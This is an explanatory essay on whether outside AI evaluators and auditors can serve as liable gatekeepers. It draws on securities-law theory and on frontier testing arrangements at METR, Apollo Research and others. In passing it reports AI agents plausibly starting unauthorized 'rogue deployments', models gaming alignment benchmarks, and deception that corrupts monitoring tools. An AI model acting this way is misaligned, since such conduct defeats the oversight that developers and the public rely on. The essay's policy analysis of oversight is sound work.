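# Whether AI evaluators meet the conditions for effective gatekeeper liability

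## What gatekeeper liability requires and who tests AI models

Gatekeeper liability is legal responsibility for failing to prevent someone else's wrongdoing. The gatekeeper usually gained little from the wrong but could have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. The usual defendants are law firms, accountants and investment banks, and the wrongdoer is usually their client. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) ranks it among the most common legal strategies against corporate wrongdoing.

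Lawmakers have begun to look for outsiders who could play a similar part in artificial intelligence. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, US state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors to help assess the risks of advanced models. A few companies, called developers, train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and decide when to release them. Other organizations test some of those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Once outsiders do this work, a natural next proposal is to make testers pay when they miss a danger and people are harmed.

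Gatekeeper liability works only on third parties that have something the wrongdoer needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, not on everyone who might have noticed a problem. An AI evaluator is any organization outside the developer, private or public, that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Whether evaluators meet this condition has to be considered before how much they should pay for their mistakes, because if they don't meet it, the threat of payment may not make anyone safer.

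### The underwriter and the false prospectus

Suppose a company hires an investment bank as underwriter for its first public sale of shares. The bank agrees to sell the shares and stand behind the prospectus, the document that describes the business to investors. It checks the revenue figures, finds that the company's managers have inflated them, and withdraws. If the company cannot sell its shares without an underwriter, and no other bank will take the job, investors keep their money.

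The bank has a legal reason to check as well as a commercial one. Laby (2006) recounts in *Differentiating Gatekeepers* that the US Securities Act of 1933 put responsibilities on underwriters, auditors and company directors. An underwriter that sells securities with a false prospectus may have to compensate the buyers unless it can show that it investigated with proper care, a defense known as due diligence.

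Most later writing on gatekeeper liability starts from *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986). Kraakman, an American legal scholar, reserved the term "gatekeeper" for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and compared them with police officers on the beat. The comparison is loose because an officer can arrest a suspect, while a gatekeeper can only refuse to help. Refusing disrupts the misconduct only if the help was necessary.

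### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman's 1986 article set four conditions for imposing this kind of liability (p. 61, quoted in Zittrain, 2006, *A History of Online Gatekeeping*).

Gatekeeper liability first requires "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". If fines and prison sentences kept managers honest, a second layer of enforcement would add cost with little benefit. Direct penalties fail when the wrongdoer is hard to find, expects to profit even after paying, or has no money left by the time the harm comes to light. The early internet, Zittrain's subject, is an example. In 1997 Congress allowed prosecution of people who willfully shared copyrighted works online without seeking a profit. But the copying came from many individuals doing one another small favors, enforcement budgets did not grow to match, and infringement did not return to its earlier level. Regulators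 looked instead to the companies that carried and hosted the material.

The second condition is "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". Clients hire a bank partly for its reputation, so one scandal can drive away many later clients. Where fear of that loss makes the bank careful enough, liability is unnecessary. Scholars disagree about how often it does. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, describes an older literature that treated reputation as the main check on gatekeepers, and objects that reputation is an asset like any other, which a rational firm will sacrifice when the gain exceeds the loss.

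Some invented numbers show what liability adds. Let F be the bank's fee, p the chance that the fraud comes to light, R the future business that the bank would then lose, and D the damages that it would owe. A bank that cares only about profit refuses the job when

p × (R + D) > F.

If the fee is $5 million and the bank has a 20% chance of being discovered and losing $15 million of business, but faces no liability, its expected loss is $3 million. That is less than the fee, so the bank goes ahead. Adding $20 million in damages raises the expected loss to $7 million, so the bank refuses. Much of the legal debate is about how to set these damages. Partnoy and the law professor John Coffee both favor strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays whether or not it was careless, but they limit the amount differently. Partnoy would let gatekeepers agree to bear a percentage, above a legal minimum,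 of the client's liability. Coffee would tie the amount to a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently earned from that client.

Kraakman's third condition requires "gatekeepers who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", and who can do so "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Gatekeepers therefore need both the willingness and the power to prevent misconduct. The prospect of damages can make them willing, but it does not give them the power. A bank that faces ruin if a fraud succeeds will try hard to stop it, but it cannot do so if the company can sell its shares without the bank.

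The gatekeeper must be able to withhold something the misconduct cannot proceed without, such as a signature, a certificate or a service. Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* reads Kraakman this way, treating the essential certification as the gate. The wrongdoer must also be unable to get around the refusal, either by finding a more willing supplier or by doing without what was withheld.

A third party can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a country required an underwriter for every share sale and twenty banks offered the service, each bank would provide something essential, but a fraud that one bank refused could go ahead a few weeks late if another accepted it. A small company followed by only one analyst could not replace that analyst, but it would not need an analyst's approval to sell shares, so a hostile report may well scare off some buyers but would not block the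 sale. Alternatives can also appear over time. Partnoy cites the legal scholar Donald Langevoort's 1985 suggestion that new technology might create more ways to raise capital and so end the investment banker's role as gatekeeper.

Legislation can close some of these routes. US federal law requires public companies to file financial statements that an independent accountant has audited. A company that dislikes its auditor may look for another, but it cannot go without one. If every available auditor has the same duties and liability, the replacement should be about as reluctant as the original to sign false accounts. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that a gatekeeper has the most leverage where the client must obtain its certificate.

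Finally, Kraakman required "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost". Some frauds are too well hidden for a reasonable search to find. Partnoy's example is Aurora Foods, an American company whose managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and creating a second set of books. Holding auditors liable for missing such frauds would improve detection very little for the money spent.

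A badly drawn liability rule can discourage gatekeepers from looking for misconduct. In 1991 a federal court cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for a defamatory newsletter on its system because the court believed (wrongly, according to Zittrain) that CompuServe could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as the publisher of a defamatory message because Prodigy did screen. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive in future. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision, but the episode shows why Kraakman's wording includes "induce to detect". Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent parties, since a bank worried about liability will investigate honest companies too, charge them for it, and turn some of them away.

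### Whistleblowers, bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman distinguished three roles third parties can play in interfering with misconduct. In Zittrain's simplified account, a whistleblower alerts the authorities to possible wrongdoing. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple check, such as an age check. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client, understands its business, and can monitor and influence its conduct. Lawyers and accountants with a regular client are often in that position.

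Whistleblowing fits the definition of gatekeeping least well, because a whistleblower needs information but need not control anything the wrongdoer wants. The duties to report misconduct and to stop it can also conflict. Henning (2017), in *The New Corporate Gatekeeper*, describes growing pressure on company lawyers to report misconduct to the government as well as stop it. Henning thinks this puts in-house lawyers in an almost untenable position, because it assumes an independence from management that they may not have. A client that expects its lawyer to report misconduct may also tell the lawyer less.

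AI testing takes forms that resemble each of the three. An evaluator acts as a whistleblower when it publishes an alarming result or passes it to a government. It acts more like a bouncer when it tests a model against a fixed threshold before release, such as whether the model can give a novice working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Such a test sorts models into acceptable and unacceptable along one dimension, without much inquiry into how the developer runs its business. Longer engagements are more like chaperoning, because reviewers read the developer's safety arguments, question its staff, come back when the model changes and suggest fixes. The same organization may do all of this for different developers, or for one developer at different times.

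These similarities are in the work evaluators do, and they don't establish that evaluators have a gatekeeper's power. A bouncer can refuse entry, but an evaluator can run the same kind of check whether or not it can block a model's release.

### Two meanings of "gatekeeper"

Much of the confusion about AI evaluators comes from the word "gatekeeper", which later writers have used more loosely than Kraakman did. In 2003 Coffee still tied the term to consent, defining gatekeepers as independent professionals whose refusal to give an approval or a rating may leave a corporation unable to complete a transaction or keep a status it wants. Henning lists this definition among several in a footnote. In 2004 Coffee defined a gatekeeper as "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors". This later definition does not require the client to need the certificate.

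Partnoy called the 2004 definition narrower than the ones many other scholars used. It is narrower in that it covers only those who vouch for information to investors, but it is wider than Kraakman's on the point that matters for liability, which is whether a gatekeeper can block a company's plans. Coffee's *Understanding Enron*, an essay on the energy company's collapse in 2001, lists securities analysts alongside auditors and attorneys, though a company can usually proceed despite an analyst's objections.

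Other writers define gatekeepers more broadly. Laby includes anyone who monitors conduct in the capital markets to limit wrongdoing, including advisers who approve nothing. *Green Gatekeepers* applies the term to firms that certify environmental claims, although companies mostly hire these firms by choice. Langenbucher, who finds no settled terminology in the field, uses "AI-gatekeepers" for organizations that monitor, validate or certify compliance with AI laws, whether or not companies are required to use them.

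Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* draws the distinction most clearly, in a footnote that separates organizations that only certify quality from those that can also restrict access to the market. The paper then uses "gatekeeper" for both, which is reasonable in a study of how certification works but less helpful when the subject is liability. Evaluators that certify models are gatekeepers in this broad sense, but only gatekeepers that can restrict market access can stop misconduct. Arguing that evaluators should be liable for failing to stop misconduct because they are gatekeepers therefore assumes, without showing, that they can restrict access.

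### The organizations that test models

Some AI evaluators are small research organizations that began as nonprofits. METR, in California, measures, among other things, the length of tasks an AI agent can complete on its own, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or its developer. These organizations employ mostly researchers and often publish their results as technical reports.

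Governments test models too. The UK has its AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards agency. Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper covers private parties, so public institutes don't fit the theory neatly. They are still relevant because they do a good deal of the testing, and because a government could in principle give its own institute powers that a private tester could never obtain by contract.

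Commercial auditors make up the rest. Langenbucher divides this market, which extends well beyond frontier models, into established firms, new entrants and publicly accredited bodies. Large accounting firms have begun to sell "AI audits", with PwC reportedly the furthest along, while many of the new entrants specialize in one technical question or one law. The accredited bodies include the European Union's notified bodies, which member states authorize to check products against EU rules. Some of these reviews are voluntary and others are required by law. Reviewing whether a hiring tool complies with discrimination law is also very different from testing whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack.

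### From access to published report

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Evaluation methods include benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

In an ordinary test, the developer first decides who may examine its model and in what form. Often the tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs (black-box access). With deeper access, the tester can also study the model's internal workings. The evaluator then chooses which dangers to look for, builds or borrows suitable tasks, and decides what will count as success. Running the tests needs computing power and, for an AI agent, a simulated environment with tools. Software scores some of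 the answers and people judge others. Analysts then have to work out whether a poor score reflects a real limit of the model or a fault in the test. Finally, the evaluator writes up the findings and publishes them if its agreement with the developer allows.

A joint exercise held in 2025 by an international network of government AI institutes shows how several organizations can share these steps. It tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and did the main testing and analysis. Researchers from Kenya's institute built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test material into Kiswahili, annotated data, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of the Kenyan institute running a model itself, although its staff are among the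 named authors of the exercise's published report.

Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten member institutes across the network's three published exercises and found the same division of labor, with the institutes that led each exercise also running the models. They argue that independent evaluation requires freedom to choose methods and report findings without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep doing so. A tester may have one of these without all of them. This matters for liability because a court would need to know who could have found the danger. An institute that wrote some of the tasks but never ran the model could hardly be held responsible for missing something that only further runs would have revealed.

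## The view that AI evaluators do not qualify as gatekeepers

Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* argues at length against applying the liability rules for financial gatekeepers to the firms that check AI. She calls these firms gatekeepers but argues that most of them lack the leverage on which the financial theory depends. She opposes strict liability, including modified versions like those Partnoy and Coffee proposed for financial markets. She says hardly anyone has yet proposed strict liability for AI auditors, so she is mainly warning against future proposals.

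The paper is about compliance auditors and certifiers in general. A typical case is a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan and hires an outside firm to check that the system does not discriminate. Arguments about such auditors may not apply to testers of frontier models such as METR.

Part of the case comes from finance. Auditors are the standard example of a gatekeeper, yet neither the US nor Germany made them strictly liable to investors after the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public board to supervise auditors, moved control over them to the client's audit committee, and barred them from selling that client various consulting services. Germany raised the caps on what auditors may owe the company that hired them, and removed the caps for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. Legislators may have been wrong to stop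 there, but anyone who wants strict liability for AI auditors has to explain why it suits them better than it suits financial auditors, who belong to a licensed profession with settled rules.

### Clients that can decline

Langenbucher points out that a firm can escape the threat of a gatekeeper's refusal if the law lets it use its own legal and compliance departments instead of an outside auditor.

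The European Union's AI Act generally lets a company that builds a high-risk system, such as one used for hiring or credit scoring, assess the system itself. The Act's drafters originally wanted outside bodies to do this, but lawmakers decided not to rush member states into setting them up. A company that prefers an outside certificate can usually choose the certifier. Outside assessment is mandatory in a few cases. The Act requires it for some biometric systems if official technical standards do not exist or the maker has not fully applied them, and New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

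An auditor who faces heavy damages may refuse to approve a credit-scoring system, but where the law allows self-assessment, the builder can sign its own declaration and proceed without the auditor's approval.

This argument applies almost unchanged to frontier testing. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it carries out under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers also employ many of the people best able to run such tests, so they can probably do without an outside evaluator more easily than a bank that bought its software from a vendor. Langenbucher, however, expects investors to start asking for outside checks even where no law requires them, which could give evaluators some commercial leverage.

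### Unsettled concepts and changing rules

Financial auditors apply terms with fairly settled meanings, such as a "material" error or a "going concern", which is a company that can stay in business. Langenbucher observes that AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. The people who have to apply these terms include programmers, who expect precise definitions, and lawyers, who are used to vague ones. An AI auditor has to get them to understand one another before it can look for faults.

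The rules are changing too. Legislators have tried to foresee particular risks in a fast-moving field, so their laws cover some harmless practices and miss some harmful ones. New York City's bias audit, for example, uses a ratio that captures only some forms of discrimination. An auditor who relies on today's measure may look careless if courts or standard-setters later adopt a different one. Langenbucher concludes that lawsuits and insurance would both be expensive because the outcomes of cases would be hard to predict, and that nervous auditors would recommend more precautions than the risks justify.

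One weakness of this argument is that uncertainty about proper care is a bigger problem for negligence, the usual alternative, than for strict liability. Under strict liability, courts do not have to work out what reasonable care would have been, which Langenbucher acknowledges is one of its traditional attractions. But they still have to decide whether the auditor's certificate was wrong, and if the certificate says that a system is fair, there may be no agreed answer.

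Frontier testers have one advantage, which is that whether a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen is a question of fact, however hard it is to test, and answering it doesn't require choosing between rival definitions of fairness. In other respects the argument applies more strongly to them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems) "nascent", and says that even this is generous. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

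AI auditors also have to make predictions, which Langenbucher thinks will raise their error rate. Frontier work involves a lot of prediction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to detect and shut down. It expected the danger to increase substantially within months. If a court held METR strictly liable whenever such a judgment proved wrong, METR would pay for errors that careful researchers could easily make.

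### No profession like auditing

A financial auditor's opinion covers a company's whole financial position, and the auditor belongs to a regulated profession. Langenbucher finds no direct counterpart in AI. Some AI auditors are really consultants, who examine many different things using their own methods, and nobody expects them to be independent of the client. Product certifiers such as the EU's notified bodies are more independent, but they check a single product against a set of requirements.

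Auditors already face what scholars call an expectation gap, because people assume an audit would catch any error in the accounts. Langenbucher expects a wider gap in AI, where customers may read a certificate about bias or documentation as approval of the whole product. An auditor who has seen only part of a system is unlikely to be the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In a short summary of the paper, Langenbucher adds that AI auditors could face lawsuits they cannot reasonably defend.

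Frontier testers also have narrow assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organizations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Neither assignment will produce an opinion on whether a model is safe overall. It would make little sense to blame Transluce for failing to prevent a cyberattack that criminals later carried out with the model.

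Evaluators know about the expectation gap. Apollo obtained OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In 2024, METR had to correct some people's belief that it officially oversaw all the leading labs and would tell the public if anything really alarming was happening. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR also said that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

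That statement is from an earlier period, and some of it is out of date. METR now publishes risk assessments of named companies, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. But the developers still set the terms. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a related complaint from many safety researchers, who said the OpenAI program fell far short of what the company had promised.

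The 2024 disclaimer is therefore poor evidence of what METR can see today. It more strongly suggests that outsiders easily mistake testing for oversight, and a court could do the same if it inferred an evaluator's duties from the word "auditor".

### Reputation and leniency

A large accounting firm that certifies a bad system risks an established reputation, but a start-up has little reputation to lose and may win clients faster by being lenient than by being rigorous. Langenbucher therefore thinks leniency can be rational for new entrants. Established firms may sell consulting to the companies they audit, which gives them a different reason to be lenient.

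The weak reputation of new entrants is an odd objection to liability, because it is a reason to consider liability or some substitute for it. Kraakman's second condition is that private incentives are inadequate, and an auditor with no reputation at stake is a clear example. In the inequality used earlier for the underwriter, p × (R + D) > F, this auditor's lost future business R is close to zero, so it will refuse a bad client only if the damages D are large.

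The objection is stronger as a point about money, because a small firm cannot pay more than it owns. If an uninsured start-up has $1 million in assets, earns a $500,000 fee and faces a 20% chance of being found out for approving a bad system, its expected loss from damages is at most $200,000, however much a court awards. It therefore still gains by approving the system.

Nonprofits that charge the developer nothing have different incentives. METR is funded by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Because it charges no fee, F is zero, and METR has no reason to be lenient under the simple calculation.

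But developers can offer things other than money. METR relies significantly on free tokens, units of model use that companies normally sell, and it needs the companies' permission to see anything that is not public. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising note that the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Barnes mentioned the free access and said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers. METR's current policy rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff.

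For METR, F is better understood as the value of staying on good terms with developers, which is hard to put in dollars. But its donors presumably want candid findings, and METR could lose their support if a report turned out to be too lenient. The argument about leniency is probably weaker for METR than for a start-up that sells certificates, though it still applies. It may become stronger again as commercial firms enter the field. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but its list of evaluators includes Accenture, a large consulting company that sells many other services.

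### Disclosure and accreditation instead of damages

Langenbucher proposes rules that would apply before anything goes wrong, instead of strict liability. AI auditors would publish their testing methods and standards in general form. They would issue only a compact certificate or score for each client, describing what they had tested without revealing how the client met the requirements. Customers could see who had passed, developers could prepare for the tests, and lawmakers and rival auditors could learn from one another's methods. Langenbucher accepts that auditors would have to disclose methods that may be their main commercial advantage, and that publication could lock in poor standards too early.

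Langenbucher would also base auditors' accreditation on the EU's rules for notified bodies, which must be independent of the companies they assess and of those companies' competitors. Their staff must be competent and may not have helped design or market the system, and they may not do consulting work that could compromise their judgment. Something like an audit committee at the client company would deal with the auditor, so that the auditor could raise concerns without depending on the managers whose work it was criticizing. Langenbucher concedes that directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI can be hard to find.

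The independence rules would suit frontier testing reasonably well, though they might exclude some of the few people who understand it. A compact score would suit it badly because it would hide uncertainty about the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Publishing methods is also riskier when the test concerns pathogens, or when a developer could train its next model to pass it.

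### Duties without a veto

If Langenbucher is right about optional auditors, and frontier testers are in the same position, then Kraakman's third condition fails. Damages cannot prevent harm by making the tester refuse, because the developer can go ahead anyway. Testing can still be useful without a veto, because the evaluator can give information to people who can act on it in other ways, including governments, customers and the developer's own staff.

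In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR said publicly that it was plausible those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In May, when METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report along the lines the review had anticipated. This suggests that METR may have influenced the report, but it does not show which of them prompted the changes.

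The value of such reports depends on what the developer allows the evaluator to publish. In the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, but readers could only partly check the basis for its conclusions.

An evaluator that cannot veto a release still has some duties. If it reports tests it never ran, it misleads the people who rely on the report. A legislature or court could penalize that without treating the evaluator as a gatekeeper.

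Langenbucher discusses a case in which a certifier's liability depended on the duty each court recognized. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had assessed the company. A patient sued TÜV, arguing that unannounced inspections or a look at the company's invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general obligation to do either, and left the question of damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then cleared TÜV, finding that it could rely on the documents the manufacturer supplied. French courts found TÜV negligent in issuing certificates, which made compensation possible for thousands of victims. The EU later made unannounced visits compulsory.

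The implants could not go on sale without a safety marking, which gave TÜV more power than a voluntary AI evaluator has. The case therefore does not settle what a voluntary evaluator owes. But the German and French courts disagreed about how carefully TÜV should have checked. A court could also ask how carefully an evaluator with no veto should have checked before assuring the public that a model cannot help with a cyberattack.

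## The view that law can turn evaluators into gatekeepers

Langenbucher's objection applies to auditors that clients can decline to use, but a legislature could remove that choice. Company auditors have leverage because the law requires their opinion. On this view, AI evaluators lack that leverage only because no statute yet requires theirs.

Gatekeeping in other industries also came about through law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after 1937, when a drug containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Some aircraft certification became compulsory in 1926, with support from industry leaders who believed that commercial flying needed federal safety standards to reach its potential.

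A duty to undergo an audit would not be enough. The US securities regulator also generally does not accept accounts with an adverse audit opinion. Without that rule, a company could pay for an audit, publish the bad result and carry on.

An equivalent law for AI would forbid developers to release a frontier model without a favorable opinion from a licensed evaluator. It would impose the same duties on every licensed evaluator, so that a developer would gain little by switching, and require developers to give evaluators access to their records. Evaluators would then have the power to prevent misconduct, which is the part of Kraakman's third condition that liability for damages cannot meet. Better access would also help with the fourth condition, detection at reasonable cost, although evaluators would still lack any tests that researchers have not yet developed.

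### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments require AI developers to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies do not answer to voters. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, a company the proposal would regulate.

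The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it. They could write rules, monitor developers' systems and collect fines. Each developer would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They should not be able to compete by being lenient, because each would have to keep showing the government that its methods achieved the required outcome. The government could suspend, restrict or revoke the license of any regulator that failed.

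Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that frontier models help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model did not help non-state groups produce listed toxins. At first the panel would decide what "high confidence" meant, and more specific measures could follow.

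In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government has the clearest power of refusal because it can deny a regulator a license. The proposal does not expressly let a regulator block a release, though a legislature could add that power by making the regulator's approval a condition of sale. The closest example is about facial recognition, where each country decides which of seven private regulators to accept. A company whose regulator has no license in a country must hire another or stay out of that market. Even if regulators could block releases, a developer refused by one would go to another, so the release would stop only if all of them refused.

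The scheme needs switching between regulators to be easy, because competition is supposed to drive them to invent better methods. From Kraakman's standpoint, easy switching is dangerous unless all regulators are about equally strict, so the scheme depends heavily on the government noticing leniency. The government can do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but catastrophes are too rare to count. If a lax regulator passes models that carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and during that time its record will look as good as a strict regulator's. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that it would have to recruit more technical staff.

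They also name two cases in which governments relied on outside checks and supervised them badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for mistaken ratings and had no formal government oversight. Several laws referred to their ratings, as Langenbucher notes, so legal rules created part of the demand for them. The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model whose two crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's own employees. In an internal survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management. The regulator could have refused to certify the plane, but it depended on Boeing for much of its information.

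A further difficulty is that there are only a handful of frontier developers. This mostly removes one advantage that Hadfield and Clark claim, that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 AI companies. They concede that a competitive market in regulators would be hard to sustain where two or three companies make a type of AI. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such markets, raises the question of whether start-up regulators could avoid being bought by the AI companies. A market in regulators therefore seems better suited to AI products that many companies make, such as hiring tools, than to frontier models.

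### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* starts from what an auditor would need to see. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and the many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although not every co-author endorses every claim. The paper calls for outside auditors to verify what developers say about safety and security, and to compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because a favorable finding about one public model may provide little information about a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

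Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the developer opens | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safety filters off; a few internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
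| 2. Moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or hardware |
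| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that experts have not thought of |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level one. For the higher levels, one of their suggestions is to place auditors inside the company, as bank supervisors do. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, which began later that year, resembles this arrangement.

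Higher levels let the auditor see more but give it no power to forbid anything. An auditor at the fourth level could inspect a data center at short notice and still be unable to delay a launch.

The developer can refuse the audit unless a law or customer requires it. If it accepts the audit but withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client restricts their work. The auditor can also decline to give a favorable conclusion, and its earlier certificate should lapse when the model changes materially. These measures make the model harder to sell to anyone who insists on a certificate, but they don't prevent its release.

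Brundage and colleagues want governments to be among those customers, especially when they buy AI for health care or defense. But they acknowledge that some developers do not sell to governments, and that Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritize external deployment. They discuss legally requiring audits but do not recommend a particular form of requirement. One obstacle is that existing regulations generally require a developer to have a safety policy but set few requirements for what the policy must achieve. A company could therefore pass an audit against its own policy because the policy was weak. A legislature that wanted to give the auditor a veto would first have to decide what level of risk justified using it.

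Both proposals rely more on the loss of a license than on damages, which makes sense for small evaluators. Damages could cost the start-up described earlier at most $200,000 on average, less than its $500,000 fee. If it also had a 20% chance of losing a license worth $3 million in future profits, its expected loss would rise to $800,000, and it would do better to refuse the bad client. The threat works only if evaluators believe the government will carry it out. If there were just two or three licensed evaluators, they might doubt it, because revoking one license could leave developers waiting for months.

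Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors from some lawsuits. They fear that auditors, who have far less money than developers, would otherwise turn down the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most useful. The protection would depend on the auditor following good practice, and it should not let both the auditor and the developer escape liability. This proposal is far from strict liability, so people who agree that the law should make evaluators gatekeepers may still disagree about whether evaluators should be liable for their mistakes.

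### Coffee's test of the company auditor

The company auditor is the main precedent for this view, but in the 2001 working paper *The Acquiescent Gatekeeper*, Coffee argued that even auditors did not meet the conditions for effective gatekeeper liability. Coffee began from the standard theory that, as Langenbucher reports it, a gatekeeper's reputation must be worth more than anything it could gain by misrepresenting one client. The law had already given auditors leverage by requiring their certificate, so their weakness lay in what they stood to gain or lose.

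Part of the problem was that people inside an accounting firm can find it rational to accommodate the client managers they deal with, even though the firm may have thousands of clients. Consulting made this worse. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. If Andersen had expected a 20% chance of discovery and had compared only fees with penalties, it would have taken a penalty of about $125 million to outweigh the audit fee, and about $260 million to outweigh both fees.

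In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee added that the expected cost of lawsuits had fallen during the 1990s while the benefits of going along with managers had risen. In 1994, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that investors could not sue people who had merely aided a securities fraud. Coffee was not surprised that companies then manipulated their earnings more often and had to correct more of their published accounts.

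This account gives some support to the case for liability. If auditors gave way to clients more easily once lawsuits became less of a threat, a stronger threat might make them stricter. But the rewards for giving way grew in the same years, so we cannot tell from that decade how much difference liability made on its own. The account does suggest that a required opinion is worth little if the person who gives it has good reasons to please the client.

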